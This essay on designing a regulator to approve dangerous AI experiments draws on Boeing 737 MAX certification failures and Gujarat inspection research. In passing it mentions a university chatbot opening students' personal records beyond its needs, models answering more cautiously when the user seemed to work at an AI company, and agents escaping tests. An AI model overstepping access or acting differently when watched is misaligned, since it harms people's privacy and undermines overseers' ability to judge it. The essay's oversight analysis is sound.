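An AI regulator could follow a good procedure and still approve an experiment that ends in disaster, because most of what it knows about the experiment comes from the developer and the auditor. American aviation officials were in this position with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months. They had long experience and the power to refuse approval, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking for them.

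### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a programme that lets a manufacturer set up an internal unit to do certification work on the agency's behalf. The unit's members stay on the company's payroll. As Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains, they can review a new design and find that it complies with the rules, and the FAA then assesses their work before issuing the certificate. The FAA said in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) that this would let it concentrate on the most safety-critical matters, but it could do so only if it knew which matters those were.

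The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly.

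Democratic congressional staff spent 18 months investigating what went wrong. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they describe several things that the FAA didn't know:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.
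- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One FAA representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but didn't pass them on to the FAA.
- In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials responsible learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

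The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out which switches would cut power to the tail control, and the crew landed safely. But the captain didn't record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same plane and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

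On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

#### What the inquiries found

The House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the FAA's representatives, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including in a dispute about lightning protection on another aircraft. The committee called this regulatory capture.

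The Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) gives a less sinister explanation. It concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but the FAA still didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An official who thought MCAS was a small addition to an old system had no obvious reason to examine it more closely. The two accounts are compatible, but the inspector general's is more worrying for AI, because an honest regulator could make the same mistake.

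A company can also influence independent re-testing of its product. While the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots would respond to an MCAS failure, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

#### The reforms and delegation in 2026

In December 2020, Congress passed an Act repealing 2018 provisions that had told the FAA to streamline certification, partly by making full use of delegation (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). Those provisions had become law only weeks before the Lion Air crash. The Act also prohibits undue pressure on members of a manufacturer's certification unit. Since January 2022, the U.S. Code has required the FAA to approve the people whom aircraft designers select for these units. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*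 adds that FAA safety advisors must keep in touch with unit members throughout certification, and that supervisors who interfere can face civil penalties.

These reforms didn't solve all of Boeing's problems. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that Boeing mechanics hadn't properly refitted the four bolts that secured it, and that the FAA's oversight of such work had been ineffective, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

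The FAA has nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished plane is safe to operate. It had stopped the company from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months of comparable findings, the agency let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the agency has also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 planes a month to 47.

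A regulator can sensibly decide whether to trust a company with work again by doing the same work in parallel, and an AI regulator could do this with a developer it had caught hiding evidence. But Boeing knew which weeks it was doing the checks, and both sides may have missed the same defects. The checks also compare a finished plane with its approved design, so they wouldn't have caught a design flaw like MCAS. In November 2026, the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers.

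### Losing the skill to question an assessment

People learn to judge safety work partly by doing it. When a regulator hands the work to others, its staff get less practice, and its best engineers may leave for jobs where they can still do it. Their replacements know the work only from reports, so eventually nobody at the regulator can tell which decisions are safe to delegate.

Three unions representing FAA staff (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME) feared something like this in 2017, before the crashes. In *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"*, posted online in 2019, they objected to a plan to cut the share of certification resources directly involved in approvals from about 40% to 15%. Unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the inspector general later found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were struggling to balance certification with oversight. In a draft 2020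 survey cited by the House committee, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too many certification activities.

An AI regulator should worry if all its questions to a developer come from the auditor's report, or if its staff can't explain a test environment without the developer's slides. Its assessors should spend several weeks a year running tests themselves to keep their skills. Developers should also have to list everything new in an experiment, including changes they consider minor, so that the regulator decides which ones matter. Such a rule would have prevented Boeing from avoiding scrutiny of MCAS by presenting it as part of an older system.

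### When approval becomes routine

Most applications will be for safe experiments, so an assessor who approves everything will nearly always be right. In the earlier example, an experiment that both the developer and the auditor clear has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being dangerous. At 15 full approvals a year, the regulator would see a dangerous one about once every 93 years, and few people can keep reading carefully for an entire career without finding anything.

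A series of small changes makes this worse. Suppose a developer asks ten times for permission to run 20% more agents than before. Each request looks modest, but after the tenth approval the developer is running more than six times as many agents as at the start. The regulator should compare each request with the last experiment it examined in full, instead of the last one it approved, and order a new full review once the total difference is large.

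Falling review times can be an early sign that assessors are checking applications less carefully, though they may also mean that the applications have improved. Stronger signs are that assessors copy conditions from one approval to the next or haven't asked for new evidence in months. The regulator can test its assessors by slipping fictional applications with planted flaws into their queue, as it would to test auditors. If assessors miss a serious flaw, a colleague should re-examine the real applications they approved around the same time.

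### When everyone assumes somebody else checked

A developer may take less care because an auditor will check its work, the auditor may leave a difficult question to the regulator, and the regulator may rely on the auditor's signature. The House committee found that the FAA's offices shared too little information about MCAS. This helps explain how one group could approve removing MCAS from the manual without knowing that Boeing had made it more powerful.

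Sometimes nobody is responsible for tracking incidents. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), August, who audits AI systems, describes a university chatbot that had started opening students' personal records when it only needed to answer general questions. Engineers noticed this in the logs and fixed it, but they kept no official record because no rule required one and it was nobody's job.

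A regulator can test for this problem by choosing a claim from an application and asking who checked it. If the developer, the auditor and the regulator's own staff each name somebody else, the claim has probably gone unchecked. The regulator can also look for phrases such as "outside our scope", especially when they appear in every report on the same experiment.

To prevent this, the regulator could keep a list of the claims the safety case depends on and who checked each one. In the sample test of 200 bug-fixing agents, the list would include claims about the filter and the monitor, and the claim that both are unlikely to fail together. One official should sign a statement that the whole experiment is safe enough and be required to explain any gaps in the list. Anyone who checks a claim should also have a legal duty to report serious doubts directly to the regulator, even if the developer's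 managers consider the matter closed.

### When a certificate encourages more risk

Approval can make each experiment safer and still increase the total risk, because developers may respond by running more experiments. Suppose a cautious developer runs 10 tests a year without an approval system, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a serious escape. The chance of at least one escape is about 2% a year. If audits halve the risk of each test but the developer now feels safe enough to run 50, the chance rises to nearly 5%. The total risk goes up whenever the number of tests grows by a larger factor than the risk of each test falls.

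Other people may also become less careful when they trust an assessment. Lorica recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many shaky mortgage-backed securities. The banks paid for those grades, but even an honest mistake in a grade can do harm, because investors who trust it look less closely at what they are buying.

The MAX's certificate had a similar effect after the first crash. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the problem and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In a December 2018 analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency would probably not have certified a new plane with that forecast.

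A regulator should be concerned if a developer reduces monitoring after approval, cites the approval in its advertising, or tells staff not to worry because the government has checked. The approval document should therefore permit only a particular test under stated conditions and list what nobody could verify. The regulator should also limit the combined risk of all approved experiments, and approval should never protect a developer from paying for the harm it causes.

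### Where to look: the 2018 Gujarat study

A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that choosing what to inspect matters at least as much as inspecting more, the obvious response to all four problems. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) examined the regulator's own inspectors rather than the private auditors tested in the 2013 study.

With the regulator's help, the researchers chose a group of industrial plants at random and doubled how often inspectors visited them. Officials could not choose which plants in the group got the extra visits, which were assigned at random. Inspections of the other plants continued as before.

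Overall compliance rose only slightly, even though plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. In an earlier version of their paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

To explain this, the researchers modeled how officials enforced the rules, using records of 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator. Officials mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, and they already had some idea of who those were. They ordinarily inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra random inspections mostly went to plants that officials had good reason to leave alone. According to Duflo and colleagues, the average inspection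 in the treatment group imposed only about half as much cost on a plant as an ordinary inspection.

In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections of plants that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The researchers didn't test the two methods directly, so this figure depends on their model. They also found that officials had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

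Suppose 6 of 300 applications to run AI experiments hide a serious flaw, and the regulator has time to investigate 30. Choosing 30 at random would include an average of 0.6 flawed applications. If experienced staff could choose 30 that included three of the flawed ones, they would investigate five times as many. To do that, they would need to know things like which team had unexplained gaps in its logs last year, which someone who only reads finished reports is unlikely to know.

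Random checks are still useful because they show whether auditors report honestly and can turn up problems at companies that officials wrongly trust. An AI regulator should use most of its investigation time on experiments its staff find suspicious and keep the rest for random checks. It should also record why it chose each target, so that outsiders can see whether it is sparing a favoured company.

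### How many experts the regulator needs

Targeting requires experts on the regulator's own staff. In the earlier example, six developers file 300 applications a year, 15 of them for full approval. The table gives invented but reasonable figures for the work that the regulator shouldn't delegate.

| Work | Assumption | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading applications | 60 days for each full approval, and 300 days for all the others | 1,200 |
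| Repeating tests | Nine full-approval experiments at 60 days each, and 24 lesser ones at 5 days each | 660 |
| Examining developers' records | One person working half-time on each developer | 660 |
| **All** | | **2,520** |

At 220 working days a year, this takes about 12 technical staff, not counting managers and lawyers. Twelve people could also include two specialists in each of the six skills an audit team needs, so the regulator wouldn't depend on one person's judgement or have to stop work when that person was ill. Each could be on call for emergencies one week in twelve.

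The nine full-approval experiments that staff re-test could be three chosen at random and six that worried them. Sixty staff days would cover a team of four for three weeks, enough to stage new escapes and count the important results again, but not to repeat everything. The developer should supply the model and the environment but not be present for the test. Boeing influenced the FAA's simulator tests, so a developer's engineers shouldn't coach the people taking part or see the test plan in advance.

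The testers should also hide who they are, because a model might respond differently to a government inspector. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company.

Direct access to records lets the regulator's staff search a developer's incident reports, monitoring alerts and list of running experiments without asking the company to select files. The law should let staff copy evidence of a violation, since the company could otherwise delete it.

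If each of the 12 specialists cost $400,000 a year and computing cost another $1.2 million, the total would be $6 million, or $1 million for each developer. Finding the specialists would be much harder than paying for them, but a regulator that can't fill these posts should approve fewer experiments until it can. If it approves the same number by relying more heavily on auditors, it will begin to lose the skills it needs to oversee the auditors.

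### Objections to approval itself

Better staffing won't satisfy critics who think governments shouldn't require advance approval at all. Guha and colleagues made an early, careful case against requiring it, though they also argued that better design could reduce many of the problems they described.

#### Protecting incumbents

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* repeats the worry that licensing would entrench a few rich companies. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) argues that rules should favour new entrants, because spreading power more widely seems safer. It calls requiring prior approval of all actions "massively onerous", but supports independent audits of frontier developers.

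The cost of audits would fall hardest on a newcomer that wants to run a dangerous experiment. A $1 million audit is 0.1% of a $1 billion research budget but 5% of a $20 million one. The regulator could charge developers in proportion to their research spending and use the money to pay for a newcomer's first audit. It shouldn't accept a higher risk from a small company, though, since an escaped agent does the same damage whoever trained it.

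#### Politics and secrecy

Castro fears that prior approval would open technical decisions to political pressure. Conner and Allen argue that the federal government's unpublished framework gives critics a further reason to worry. A president could use the approval power to punish a hostile company or help a friendly one.

The best reply is that governments can already do this. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without an approval statute, published standards or a specialist appeal panel. A good statute would require published standards and create an appeal panel, and could let a board whose members serve fixed terms decide. A determined government could still choose loyal board members, but those members would have to give reasons that a court could examine.

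#### Leaks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports embedded evaluators but wants the company to keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from what they publish. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor, told Krywko that such redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Lorica points out that publishing details of incidents could also help attackers.

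A regulator that collected every developer's test plans and records of security flaws in one place would attract spies. The regulator should leave model weights and most records on the developers' premises, where its staff can inspect them, and keep only the evidence behind its decisions. It can give the public less detail than it sees, but it should decide what to withhold, since a developer may find it hard to separate information that would endanger security from information that would embarrass the company.

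#### Work moving abroad

President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 executive order because he didn't want to get in the way of American AI leadership, according to the Hoover Institution. August, who supports stronger oversight, likewise thinks no company or country can risk stopping first.

A country with a large market could bar companies from selling a model if they had run its dangerous experiments abroad without an equivalent approval. That would discourage companies from moving their tests to avoid the rules, but it would have little effect on a foreign developer that didn't need the market, or on a foreign government's own laboratory. Only an international agreement could address those cases. Until then, legislators who adopt approval should acknowledge that they are accepting some competitive disadvantage in exchange for fewer accidents in their own country's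 laboratories.

#### Delay to safety research

Stanford HAI also warns that licensing could impede useful safety research. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* credits open-source work with most recent progress in AI safety, and many of the people doing that work couldn't afford lawyers or auditors.

Most research on older, publicly available models would fall outside the list of dangerous experiments. For work on the strongest models, safety researchers could share the licensed test facilities suggested for auditors, and the regulator could answer each request within five days. It should publish safety researchers' waiting times separately, because a short average for all applications could hide long delays for them. Some useful research would still start late, but a safety purpose can't justify an exemption, because both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents of July 2026 began as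 tests of dangerous capabilities.

#### Standards that freeze too early

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" regulation, in which officials adopt solutions before they understand the problem. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes a similar point with a short story. A safety researcher at an AI company worries about a new kind of model, but her manager replies that her job is to make sure it passes the legal standards, which Congress approved before anyone had invented the technique that worries her.

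Aviation offers some support for this objection. In 2021 the inspector general recommended that the FAA update its rule on changed aircraft to deal properly with new technology. The recommendation was still open in June 2026, more than five years later.

*Trust but Verify* accepts that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, but adds that delay can leave society exposed to serious risks. An approval system can avoid part of this dilemma if the statute sets the acceptable risk and leaves the test methods to the regulator, each with an expiry date. The researcher in the story could then file a written dissent, and the regulator could refuse an experiment that had passed every standard test. This gives officials a lot of discretion, which is another argument for requiring published reasons and a quick appeal.

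### Disclosure, liability and insurance

Many critics would prefer rules that let experiments go ahead. August proposes registration of frontier models before deployment, legal deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent audits of test environments. Ziosi and colleagues favour disclosure that public bodies can verify. Others would rely on lawsuits or compulsory insurance to make developers careful.

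These alternatives work reasonably well for harm that money can repair, but they are much weaker against an accident that kills thousands of people. If an agent steals credentials, the developer can pay for the investigation and the new security, and a public report can help other companies avoid the same mistake.

| Alternative | How it discourages danger | Why it falls short for irreparable harm |
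|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders can criticise a bad plan or learn from an incident | Nobody has to stop the experiment, and a report may come too late |
| Liability | The developer expects to pay for damage | The damage may exceed everything the developer owns, and payment can't bring back the dead |
| Insurance | The insurer charges more for dangerous work or refuses to cover it | Policies have limits, and insurers have little data on rare disasters |
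| Approval | The regulator can refuse before the experiment begins | The regulator may misjudge the danger or delay useful work |

Disclosure also helps only if someone has time to read it. According to August, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September 2026. A regulator without technical staff would struggle to pick out the few that mattered.

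Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent damage that it couldn't pay for in full. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion plans an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. A $2 billion precaution that removes the danger would be well worth the money for society, but it would cost the company more than the expected loss it prevents for the company. Larger court awards wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay them.

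Compulsory insurance could help if the insurer inspected the experiment and had enough money to cover the loss. But Lorica doubts that anyone can yet price risks that are hard to measure and have little history. An insurer that underestimated the risk would collect premiums for years and then go bankrupt along with the developer. Insurers could instead refuse to cover the most dangerous experiments. Because the insurance would be compulsory, a refusal would let a private company veto the experiment, with no public standard and probably no right of appeal.
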